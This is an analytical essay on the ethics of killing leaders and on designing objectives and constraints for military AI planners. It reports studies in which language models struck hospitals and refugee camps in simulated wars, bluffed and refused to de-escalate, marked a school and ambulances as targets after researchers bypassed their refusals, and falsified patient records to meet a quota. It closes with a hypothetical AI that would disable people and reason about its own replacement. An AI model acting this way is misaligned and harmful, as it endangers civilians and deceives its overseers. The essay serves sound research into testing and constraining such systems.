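The norm against assassination has a less noble history than these defences suggest. Thomas (2000), in *Norms and Security*, traces it from Roman times and finds that great powers banned political assassination because the ban strengthened their position against other states and non-state groups, and helped to make large-scale war look like the legitimate form of violence. Blum, citing Thomas, adds that kings and sovereigns wanted to protect themselves during the wars of aggression they routinely started.

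On this account, the norm against assassination is a bargain among rulers that protects them but leaves soldiers to die in their wars. A king who invaded his neighbour risked his army and perhaps some territory, but not his life. A large state with a strong army could easily accept a ban on assassins because it had other ways to win, whereas an assassin might be the only weapon a weak state or a rebel group could afford. Thomas also asks why the norm seems to prevail over other ethical principles such as proportionality, which might favour killing one person instead of thousands.

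A rule with a bad origin can still be good today. Kings may have created the norm against killing rulers for their own benefit, but it also protects elected leaders and the people who would die in a struggle over succession. It might even help conscripts, if killing rulers leads to longer or more frequent wars. But this reply is only as strong as the evidence for these effects, which is less visible than the thousands of dead conscripts that critics of the norm can point to.

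The norm against assassination may also now favour different states. Thomas thought it might be in decline, partly because terrorism and guerrilla warfare had grown. Since then, the killing of Khamenei has shown how much a leadership strike can depend on surveillance and air power, which are the tools of powerful states. If assassination has become easier for strong states than for weak ones, abandoning the norm would expose the rulers of weaker states most. It would do little to protect their soldiers unless the killing replaced a war, as Turner hoped, instead of starting one.

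### How many lives are enough

Many people find it hard to accept either that numbers never matter or that killing one harmless person to save two is always right. Threshold views lie between these positions, treating the rule against such killing as binding until enough is at stake and then allowing the government to break it.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer would let a state break the rules of war only in a "supreme emergency", when the alternative is a defeat likely to bring disaster to a political community. On this view, the government in the example could not assassinate the president to save 17,500 lives if it would win the war anyway. Igor Primoratz sets a higher threshold, a "moral disaster" such as genocide or the ethnic cleansing of an entire community. Both thresholds are far higher than Blum's, which is a significant saving.

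Any specific number of lives at which a rule gives way seems arbitrary. If the threshold were 10,000, a killing that saved 9,999 people would be murder, while one that saved 10,000 would be permissible. A government slightly short of the threshold could reach it by putting more people in danger. A vague threshold avoids these problems and can still be workable, since the law already relies on words such as "excessive". But it gives a government with a stake in the outcome more room to decide that its case qualifies.

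A numerical threshold would also need rules for counting the lives saved. A plan with a 10% chance of saving 200,000 people saves 20,000 on average, but nine times out of ten it saves nobody. If the threshold applies to each act, 30 assassinations that would each save 4,000 people are all forbidden, although together they would save 120,000. If it applies to the whole war, a government could group enough killings to justify any one of them. Nagel requires the gains to be overwhelmingly large and extremely certain, which would exclude the plan with a 10% chance.

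Stephen Nathanson thinks that allowing attacks on civilians in an emergency "opens the floodgates", because once one state may do it, others will claim emergencies of their own. Hayashi agrees, and argues that the difference between preventing a genocide and shortening a war then becomes a matter of degree. This may be too pessimistic about Walzer's version, which depends on the kind of disaster rather than the number of lives at stake. But under that version, leaders who were losing a war would have to judge whether their own community faced destruction.

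Nagel's position differs slightly from a threshold view. He accepts that in extreme circumstances a leader may have no choice except to do something terrible, but he holds that the act does not become right and that the leader cannot claim to have justified it. If someone killed a harmless president to prevent a catastrophe, Blum would acquit the killer because the act was right, whereas Nagel would say that the killer had still wronged the president. Nagel's view fits the model of civil disobedience better, since someone who admits to a wrong can also accept punishment for it.

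### If the forecasts are right

The hardest case for the rule is the attempt with a 90% chance of success, which saves an expected 17,500 lives. That forecast could be accurate only about deaths in this war, or also about every later death that the killing causes or prevents. The table shows how much of each defence of the rule still holds in each case.

| Defence | The forecast is right about this war | The forecast also includes every later effect |
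|---|---|---|
| Rights (Nagel) | Holds if the president is harmless | Holds, but an overwhelming and certain gain may leave no acceptable choice |
| Rules with the best results (Brandt) | Holds if commanders in general cannot recognise a good forecast | Holds only for someone who would obey the best rule even when breaking it did better |
| Convention (Mavrodes) | Holds if the killing would weaken the convention | Fails, unless breaking a shared agreement is wrong in itself |
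| Biased estimates | Fails | Fails |
| The same permission for every state (Waldron) | Holds against changing the law | The worry about abuse fails, but the objection to weighing up murder remains |
| Precedent | Holds if the later harm is large enough | Fails, because the forecast already counts it |

No government could produce the complete forecast, so in practice precedent and abuse remain serious objections even when a staff has estimated the current war correctly. But the expected harm from them has to be large enough to outweigh the lives saved. In the earlier example of a later war that would kill 200,000 people, an assassination that saved 1,250 lives would lose that benefit if it raised the chance of the later war by just under one percentage point, which is easy to believe. If it saved 17,500 lives, it would have to raise the chance by almost nine points. That is a lot to attribute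 to one assassination, especially if other states have already killed leaders.

The defences that depend on results are therefore strongest when breaking the rule is expected to save few lives. When there is good evidence that breaking it would save very many, someone who would still keep the rule needs Nagel's argument or something like it. That argument protects a president who has no part in the fighting but not one who is running the war, even if custom has long treated all heads of state as off limits.

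## How AI models behave in simulated wars and targeting tests

A planner built on a language model keeps whatever habits the model picked up in training. It may avoid killing a president even when its only instruction is to minimise deaths, or recommend bombing a hospital when nothing in its instructions favours that. To study such habits, researchers have put commercial models in charge of imaginary countries, given them legal problems from past wars and asked them to pick targets in images. The results are better evidence of how often models choose unlawful targets than of why they do.

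### Strikes on civilian sites

In October 2025 Drinkall, whose account of casualty thresholds came up earlier, published the results of 90 simulated crises. In each one, a country called Oceana launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, and four other countries decided how to respond. One model played all six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30 that ran from peace talks to air strikes. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

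All three models struck civilian targets. Newer models have since superseded all of them. Each model had 30 runs.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Each run had 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns, and even LLaMA-3.1 aimed only about 1.4% of its actions at civilians. A player choosing from the list at random would have hit civilian targets 42 times in a run, so the models were clearly avoiding them most of the time. Still, a human staff that proposed bombing a hospital or a refugee camp in two out of three exercises would not be trusted to plan another.

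The models also became more destructive as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a simulated casualty value, adapted from the non-combatant casualty value that armed forces use, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. At least one country struck a civilian target in 2.5% of early turns and 25.3% of late ones, and for LLaMA-3.1 the late figure was 47.3%. Each type of target had a fixed value, so the average rose because the models chose deadlier types. The values don't predict how many people would die, since each is the average number of casualties in three of the worst real attacks of its kind in a decade.

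Drinkall accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on their list were strikes. There were no human players for comparison. The region where the crisis was set made no clear difference to strikes on civilian targets.

The simulation also gives no reason to blame a casualty-minimising objective. The countries' profiles listed aims such as pressing an advantage or restoring deterrence, but did not include keeping deaths low. A planner minimising deaths would have had no obvious reason to bomb a refugee camp, which the list of actions described as causing extensive civilian harm. These models seem to have given civilian lives too little weight, whereas the planner in the opening example breaks the law because it counts only lives.

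### Whether models notice the law

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios in January and February 2026. They based the scenarios on real fighting since 1945 and removed the names. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military objectives next to protected buildings.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three large open models scored between 76% and 82%. Three small models, of the kind that could run on a laptop in the field, scored between 31% and 39%. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31% to 7.5% when compressed to use less memory. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites for 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19%.

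The models that named more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, and the paper concludes that most violations came from overlooking a rule rather than deliberately breaking it. This is plausible for the small models, which often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. It also fits the earlier tests of mission analysis, in which models often missed unwritten requirements. But large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything, so comparing nine models of very different sizes would probably show a link between any two skills. Three of the nine also helped grade the answers, including their own, using checklists written by military lawyers.

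Refusals were a poor sign of legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, more than twice Claude's 8.1%, but complied with the law less often when it did answer. All three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad. A military buyer would probably remove most refusals anyway, because a planner that declines to discuss war is useless to a commander. That would leave the model's knowledge of the law and its willingness to follow it.

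### Deadlines, threats and instructions

Simulated nuclear crises also test how a model behaves when it is losing. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

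The models bluffed, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The models' refusal to back down is nearly the opposite of how a planner that minimised deaths would behave. In the earlier example of the occupied province, such a planner chose the settlement at once and gave the province away. Payne's games rewarded winning, and the models played to win, so their refusal shows how they pursue a competitive goal and can't be a side effect of trying to save lives.

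Deadlines changed the results sharply. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of the rest. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. Each model played only 12 games against the other two, and the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

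*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of 320 games with four models, 80 under each condition. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Adding more countries raised the figure from 65% to 81.3%, and letting the players communicate lowered it to 42.5%. Knowing the end date made war more likely, though an engineer might think of that date as a detail of the scenario and not as part of the planner's objective.

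Short instructions can also greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With no special instructions, the average score was 6.37. When the model first had to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking an adversary, the average fell by 28%, to 4.61. When it had to write about ways to de-escalate, the average fell by 57%, to 2.76. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%. Making the model's output less random, without new instructions, lowered it by up to 48%.

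Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten games per treatment are weak evidence for that conclusion. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, but the ten ordinary games had included only about six. More importantly, the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that handed over its territory on the first day could have scored very well.

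Of these war games, this one comes closest to changing a planner's objective, and it shows that a sentence or two can be enough to alter the planner's choices. It doesn't show whether those choices would become more lawful. An instruction to reduce escalation might make a planner less willing to kill a president, because the killing looks provocative, while an instruction to reduce deaths might make it more willing.

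### Picking targets in images

The testing company Vals AI tested the most recent models in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November. The models marked people or targets in pictures instead of commanding countries. Vals tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

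One exercise used drone views of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with armoured vehicles and soldiers alongside civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. In another, models reported whether they could see people in a drone's pictures. Each time they reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the models then saw the result. The third used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, taken before the American missile strike on the school there. The images show the school beside a military complex.

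Every model marked targets at least some of the time. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 selected at least one target in the drone images 71% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6% for GPT-6 Astra. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets as soon as they were asked.

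These percentages measure willingness to take part, so a model that marked only a tank would count towards the 71% just as much as one that marked an ambulance. The law protects civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers from attack, but Vals found that models often marked them. In the second exercise, most models kept reporting people after seeing casualties. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that one scene seemed to show casualties and added, "that's fine, just report."

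In the Minab images, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it when Vals simply asked for targets. When Vals used methods it had found to overcome refusals, the same three models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials. They therefore seem to have avoided marking it at least partly because they declined the task, and a planner with its refusals removed would lose that protection.

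It is unclear why so many models marked the school. They may have recognised it and marked it anyway, which would be disregarding the law, or mistaken it for part of the complex next door, which would be an error of perception. Vals did not assess accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating one scene 32 times also reveals little about how a model would treat other schools.

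No model in these exercises had to decide whether to launch a strike, and Vals considered general-purpose models too slow for live targeting. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was working on more safeguards. OpenAI said it was preparing changes to how its models handle drones.

The main limitation for this report is that the models were never given a forbidden act that would save lives. They marked objects in a picture, with no alternative plan or forecast of deaths to consider. A model could mark every ambulance in the set and still reject an assassination that would end a war, or mark no ambulances and accept the assassination.

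### What models expect from killing leaders

A planner's recommendation also depends on its world model, which predicts what would happen after each option. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked models to forecast the war with Iran as it unfolded. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models news published before that moment and asked for an analysis and a probability, using 42 questions in all. The war began after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcome.

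The models tended to write that killing Iran's leaders was unlikely to end the war quickly. They predicted that an untested successor would escalate to look strong. GPT-5.4 wrote that "new leaders often consolidate authority by demonstrating resolve, not compromise." Gemini 3.1 Flash warned that if the state collapsed, neighbours might send troops to secure their borders. By 6 March there were rumours that Iranian intelligence had approached the CIA about a ceasefire, but the models' answers remained sceptical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that nobody in Tehran had clear authority to negotiate, and Gemini pointed out that local commanders could keep fighting without central orders.

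Most of this has held up well, given how long the war has lasted. But the models overestimated how hard it would be to find someone to negotiate with, since Iran's new leadership had enough authority to agree to the April ceasefire and the June memorandum. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also misjudged the outbreak of the war. On 27 February, the day before the bombing began, they gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the talks.

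The models may deserve less credit than they seem to, because they may have been repeating the views of experts. They had read hundreds of news articles, some of which presumably quoted experts who doubted that the killings would work. They may also have had information that the study's design was meant to exclude. One of Claude's answers for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei, which came eight days later.

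Even a perfect set of forecasts would not reveal what a model values. In the example of the province, the planner expected 20,000 deaths if the attempt on the president succeeded, and it ranked the attempt 1,250 lives ahead of the campaign. Suppose it shared these models' doubts and expected 30,000 instead. With the same one-in-four chance of success, the attempt's expected toll becomes

0.25 × 30,000 + 0.75 × 45,000 = 41,250

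which is 1,250 worse than the campaign. The planner now recommends the lawful plan, although its objective is still only to minimise deaths. It would switch back as soon as an intelligence report said that the vice-president wanted peace. A commander who saw it reject ten assassinations in a row might conclude that it respected the law, when it had only been pessimistic about successors.

### Does the objective cause the violations?

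A well-known story about a military AI that breaks the rules to meet its objective is a thought experiment. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described it as a simulation, but he later said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run one. In the story, a drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles and kills its operator, who sometimes tells it not to attack. Once it learns that killing the operator will lose it points, it destroys the communications tower that the operator is using. The story illustrates how a badly chosen objective could lead to disaster, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

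Evidence on how AI agents pursue objectives comes from civilian work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an AI agent can hit a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent must recruit at least 50 patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated the test results of 25 ineligible patients as data-entry errors and overwrote them.

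Each scenario comes in two versions that differ only in whether the request demands the result or makes clear that a good result would be welcome. The updated study tested 12 models, and the share of runs in which they broke a rule ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. On average, the rate was about 29% when the result was merely welcome and 33% when the request demanded it. The effect varied widely between models. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 27.5% to 45%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 25% to 17.5%.

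Stating a goal more forcefully sometimes makes violations more common, but most of the violations also happened under mild pressure. When asked afterwards, models often judged their own conduct unethical. This conflicts somewhat with WARBENCH, which attributes violations of the law of war to models failing to notice the rule. The results may differ because the civilian agents had written rules, whereas models in the military scenarios had to work out which rules applied. A planner could both miss some rules and break others that it has recognised.

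The clinical-trial agent made no one safer by falsifying records, and nobody would defend the fraud on moral grounds. But some philosophers accept the argument for killing a president to save 17,500 people, as a planner might recommend. Training a model not to commit fraud may therefore not teach it what to do when following a rule would lead to more deaths. The study also varied how strongly it stated the goal, but not the goal itself. None of the military tests gave a model the goal of minimising deaths and then offered it a forbidden plan that would achieve it.

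### The missing experiment

The obvious experiment would give a model the same war several times and change only the objective. The commander would ask for the plan that recovers the province with the fewest deaths on all sides in one version, the plan that wins most quickly in another, and simply which plan to adopt in a third. Any deadline would have to be the same in every version, since adding a deadline can by itself change the outcome from peace to war in these games.

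The model would choose between a lawful plan and a forbidden one. In the briefing, the researchers would state the expected deaths under each plan and instruct the model to accept the figures, so that its doubts about successors could not influence the choice. In the basic comparison, both plans would have the same total deaths, the same numbers of civilians and soldiers killed on each side, the same chance of success and the same length of war. The researchers would then gradually increase the number of lives saved by the forbidden plan. The table shows what three imaginary planners would do under the "fewest deaths" objective.

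| Planner | Plans cause equal deaths | Forbidden plan saves 1,250 lives | Forbidden plan saves 17,500 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only deaths | Either plan | Forbidden plan | Forbidden plan |
| Treats breaking the rule as if it cost 5,000 lives | Lawful plan | Lawful plan | Forbidden plan |
| Never breaks the rule | Lawful plan | Lawful plan | Lawful plan |

The point at which a model switches to the forbidden plan would measure how many lives it will give up to keep a rule. Comparing objectives would show how much the wording matters. If a model chose the forbidden plan in 5% of cases when asked for a recommendation and 30% when asked for the fewest deaths, the change in objective would account for the 25-point difference. An increase when both plans caused equal deaths would be more worrying, because breaking the rule would save no lives. It would suggest that mentioning deaths had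 made the model give the law less weight in general.

A second set of scenarios would change one legal fact and keep the casualty figures the same. In half of them, the president would be a figurehead, and killing him would be a war crime. In the other half, he would command the army, which would make him a lawful target. A model that rejected both strikes might be following the custom against attacking heads of state, or it might just tend to reject killing presidents. A model that accepted both would be ignoring the law. Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each strike was legal. If it answered correctly but still recommended the war crime, ignorance of the law could not explain the recommendation.

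Next, the researchers would remove the stated death tolls and have the model forecast deaths itself. Changing the president's legal status should alter the expected deaths only a little, perhaps because the murder of a civilian would anger the enemy more. If the forecast for the unlawful strike was thousands of deaths higher, the model might be raising its estimate because the strike is unlawful. The commander would get the lawful recommendation along with a false forecast, which someone might later use for another decision.

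To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in forbidden choices from 5% under one objective to 15% under another, a study would need about 140 scenarios for each objective, if it used different scenarios for each. Running one scenario 140 times would not be enough, because the model might respond unusually to a detail of that scenario, such as the particular president. Having military lawyers write and check the scenarios would cost far more than running the models.

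The model's choice is also only part of the decision. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, criticise AI companies for leaving the law of war and military decision support out of the safety tests that determine whether a model is fit to sell. They argue for testing the whole system, including the operators, the chain of command and how fast people have to work. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to approve a target. The last stage of the experiment would therefore show officers the planner's ranked list, give some 20 seconds and others an hour, and count how often they approved a forbidden plan because it was at the top.

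## Writing objectives and constraints for military AI

How a planner's designers write the rule against a forbidden plan determines whether an officer ever sees that plan. In the example of the occupied province, the attempt to kill the president has an expected toll of 38,750 deaths and the campaign has one of 40,000, so a planner that only counts deaths recommends the attempt. The designers can add a penalty to the attempt's score or exclude the attempt from the planner's options. In a small war both methods may produce the lawful plan, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

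### A price or a prohibition

A penalty is a number of deaths, L, that the planner adds to a plan's toll for each forbidden act. The attempt still ranks first if

38,750 + L < 40,000

so it wins whenever L is below 1,250. A penalty of 5,000 puts the campaign first. But suppose the war is a hundred times larger and every toll grows in proportion. The attempt now saves 125,000 lives, and the planner pays the 5,000 and recommends it. A large enough war will outbid any fixed penalty, and those are also the wars in which a wrong forecast would kill the most people.

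A penalty set at a share of the campaign's toll, such as 5%, grows with the war, so a larger war alone does not outweigh it. The penalty still fails if the attempt becomes more likely to succeed. With a 90% chance of success, the attempt saves an expected 17,500 lives, or nearly 44% of the campaign's toll, which far exceeds the 5% penalty.

| Design | Attempt saves 1,250 of 40,000 | Same war, 100 times larger | Attempt saves 17,500 of 40,000 |
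|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 deaths | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |
| Penalty of 5,000 deaths | Campaign | Attempt | Attempt |
| Penalty of 5% of the campaign's toll | Campaign | Campaign | Attempt |
| Hard constraint | Campaign | Campaign | Campaign |

A hard constraint removes the attempt whatever it would save. In the standard form of a constrained decision problem, the planner chooses a plan x to

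minimise D(x), subject to V(x) = 0 and R(x) ≥ r

where D(x) is the expected deaths, V(x) the number of forbidden acts in the plan, R(x) the chance of recovering the province and r the lowest chance the commander will accept. The planner compares tolls only among plans that meet both conditions. The attempt has V = 1, so its toll never enters the comparison.

A war involves many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Engineers model this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the system looks for a policy (a rule for acting in every situation) that minimises expected total cost while keeping another expected total within a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a planner allowed 0.1 forbidden acts per war can comply by attempting an assassination with a probability of 10% in each war. This lowers the expected death toll by 125, so a planner that minimises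 deaths will do it. Someone who wants no assassinations has to set the limit at zero.

Engineers often train AI systems on such problems by turning the constraint back into a penalty. They raise the penalty's weight, L, while the system breaks the rule too often and lower it once the system complies. A system that learns to follow the rule in training may still break it in use. For the constraint to be hard in practice, separate software or a person has to check each plan and discard the unlawful ones.

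One advantage of penalties is that they scale with the probability of a violation. A plan with a 10% chance of breaking the rule incurs an expected penalty of a tenth of L. A hard constraint needs some other way to handle such a plan, because almost any military plan has some chance of going wrong.

### When no plan passes

A commander's demand that every plan recover a province is a hard constraint, as is a legal prohibition. If the army could fight the campaign only by starving a town, which the law forbids, no plan would meet both constraints and the planner would return an empty list. That is the correct answer if the law outranks the mission, and the government then has to settle or find another approach. The designers have to decide beforehand which constraint takes priority, because a staff under pressure, with software that keeps returning nothing, will be tempted to relax whichever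 is easiest to change.

Ranked objectives let the planner choose a plan even when every plan contains a violation. The planner first finds the plans with the fewest expected violations and, if several tie, picks the one with the fewest expected deaths. Here it would pick the campaign, which contains one violation. The attempt averages 1.75 violations, because it contains one itself and, three times in four, fails and leads to the campaign as well.

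Minimising casualties and forbidden acts, rather than prohibiting them outright, helps when every option involves some of them. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes an AI that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. It is crucial that the AI choose the thousand deaths, but a bare prohibition on both gives it no reason to. The drawback of minimising is that a military planner always has a plan to recommend, even when it should report that the government has no lawful way to win.

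Ranked objectives also behave oddly once violations become a matter of probability. Exact ties are then rare, so a plan with a 2.0% chance of breaking a rule beats one with a 2.1% chance even if it kills 30,000 more people. An engineer might decide to treat any gap below half a percentage point as a tie. Take three plans:

| Plan | Chance of breaking a rule | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 40,000 |
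| B | 2.4% | 30,000 |
| C | 2.8% | 20,000 |

A planner that compares plans two at a time, first on legality and then on deaths, can rank three plans in a circle if it treats small differences in legality as ties. Plan B beats plan A because they tie on legality and B kills fewer people. Plan C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A is better on legality by too much to count as a tie. The planner's choice then depends on the order in which it compares the plans. Setting one limit on legal risk for every plan, such as 3%, removes the circle, and C wins because it kills the fewest people.

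### Filtering before the search

Designers can also keep forbidden acts out of the search, for example by removing protected people and places from the list of possible targets before the planner starts. This leaves fewer forbidden plans for a final filter to catch, which matters because a long search tends to find plans that the filter wrongly allows.

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, 30 of them unlawful, and a filter has a 95% chance of catching each unlawful one. The chance that at least one gets through is 79%. If one does, and unlawful plans save the most lives, an unlawful plan will rank first. If the designers clean the target list beforehand and the planner writes only three unlawful plans, the chance that one gets through falls to 14%. Applying a second filter to the original 30 would lower it to 7%, but only if the second filter's mistakes were independent of the first's. Two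 filters built on the same language model would probably miss the same plans.

Even if every target on a list is lawful, the plan may not be, so somebody has to check the finished plan as well. A plan to bomb a bridge, a railway and a port may contain only lawful targets and still amount to starving a city. Proportionality also depends on the advantage that an attack brings to the rest of the plan, so nobody can assess it from a list of targets.

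The check also has to be repeated when the army acts. A civilian official who was directing attacks on Monday may have stopped by Thursday, and on one reading of the law he is then protected. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for such checks, mainly for commercial AI agents. It registers each AI system to an identified legal person and attaches legal instruments that software evaluates at each act, using the law then in force. The proposal extends to defence, where the mission plan would be one of these instruments. The architecture would catch a change in the rules fairly easily, but it would still depend on intelligence to detect a change in what the official is doing.

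### Doubt about a target's status

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, and a planner needs one. The obvious rule is to bar an attack if the probability q that the target is a civilian exceeds a limit c.

The planner first has to work out q, which is different from a classifier's accuracy. Suppose software flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. In a town of 10,000 adults where 2% are fighters, it flags 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so a flagged person has a 73% chance of being a civilian. In a trench where 95% of the people are soldiers, that chance is 0.3%. With c at 10%, the planner may recommend attacking the flagged person in the trench but not the one in the town, although the software flags both. An engineer who used the 5% error rate as q would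 allow both attacks.

The limit also applies to each target separately. If each of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran had a 1% chance of being civilian, all of them would have met a 1% limit, but the attackers should still have expected about 130 to be civilian. A limit on the whole campaign would address this, but it would make the legality of the last strike depend on how many came before it. Setting c at zero would not work either, because it would forbid nearly every attack.

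A probability that looks correct can still rest on a bad reason. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by staff of the sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which a submarine crew uses AI to identify ships. The software cannot classify a fishing boat as military or civilian, so it prompts the user for help. A heat map of the image shows that the boat's harpoon has raised the software's confidence that the boat is military. A crew member can quickly dismiss that reason. But if the harpoon had pushed q just below the limit instead of into the middle, a system that requests help only when uncertain would not have requested it.

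The optimiser's curse can also let a protected person pass as a lawful target. Suppose 30 officials each have a true 15% chance of being protected, and the estimates of that chance have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 5%, which is low enough to pass a 10% limit. The people or software making the estimates should therefore not know which targets the planner wants.

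Legal disagreement is a different problem from uncertainty about the facts. The two lawyers who assessed the killing of Ayatollah Khamenei agreed on most of the facts and still classified him differently. If someone entered this disagreement as a 50% chance that he was a civilian, no amount of surveillance would change the number. A government has to choose a legal interpretation, say who chose it and apply it to every target, including ones it would like to treat differently.

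### Loopholes, quotas and proportionality

A planner that searches for the lowest toll will also find the gaps in a badly written rule. If the rule forbids any attack aimed at the president's home, car or office, the planner can recommend a strike on an army headquarters while he is visiting. If that kills 40 more people than a strike on his home, the attempt's advantage falls only from 1,250 lives to 1,210, so it still ranks first. The rule has then raised the toll without protecting the president. The planner might also suggest passing his location to a rival faction, which a ban on attacks by the government's own forces would not cover.

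Running the planner again with the president somewhere else can show whether it ranked the headquarters strike first because he was there. If the strike falls from first place to fortieth, his presence was the reason for it. If it stays near the top, the headquarters was probably worth attacking anyway. The test is less useful when the strike falls only from first to third, because the strike may serve more than one purpose, as those ordered by human commanders often do.

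Limits on civilian deaths can also fail because a planner may treat them as allowances. If the limit is 30 per strike and the planner is told to win as quickly as possible, it may have to choose between destroying a depot with a 91% chance of success and 28 civilian deaths, or with a 90% chance and three deaths. Both plans are within the limit, so it picks the first, killing 25 more civilians to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. It may also split a strike expected to kill 50 people into two that kill 25 each. A planner that minimised deaths would have no reason to use up the allowance, but people might still do so, because an officer who keeps rejecting strikes well below the limit may have to explain why.

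Adding a cost for every civilian death below the ceiling would stop the planner choosing the deadlier strike on the depot. It would not make the ceiling a test of proportionality. To turn that rule into arithmetic, an engineer would have to write something like

expected civilian harm ≤ k × military advantage

and then supply both a unit for military advantage and the exchange rate k. Lives saved look like a natural unit, but they would let the planner justify enormous harm. If ending the war early saves 17,500 people, almost any number of bystanders could seem acceptable, whereas the law asks about the "concrete and direct" advantage of the attack itself.

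Software can still rule out some plans without k. If two strikes each have an 80% chance of destroying the same depot, but one would kill 12 civilians and the other four, the planner can discard the first, as the duty to take precautions requires. If a third strike would kill two civilians but has only a 60% chance of success, neither remaining plan is better on both measures, and the planner should show both to a person who can be held responsible for the choice.

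### Whether rules make an AI safe

D'Alessandro argues that an AI could follow respectable moral rules perfectly and still be dangerous. The argument is directed at deontology, the family of moral theories in which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. Deontology looks like a promising basis for safe AI because many of its rules are about not harming people.

Many deontologists today reject absolute prohibitions and hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone equally. D'Alessandro applies this to having children. Creating a person causes both pain and pleasure. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, and the pleasures of a typical life do not far outweigh its pains, then having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this might expect people to use it one day to help create vast numbers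 of new lives. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it could decide to disable everyone alive now to prevent this.

The usual reply is that deontological rules apply to each agent's own acts, as in Nagel's account of murder, so the AI should not harm anyone to stop other people having children. D'Alessandro accepts this but points out that the AI would be preventing its own future acts, and that several philosophers think people may break a rule now to avoid breaking it more often later. The AI could also refuse to help or shut itself down, but D'Alessandro answers that its owners would probably replace it, and it might consider itself responsible for the replacement's acts.

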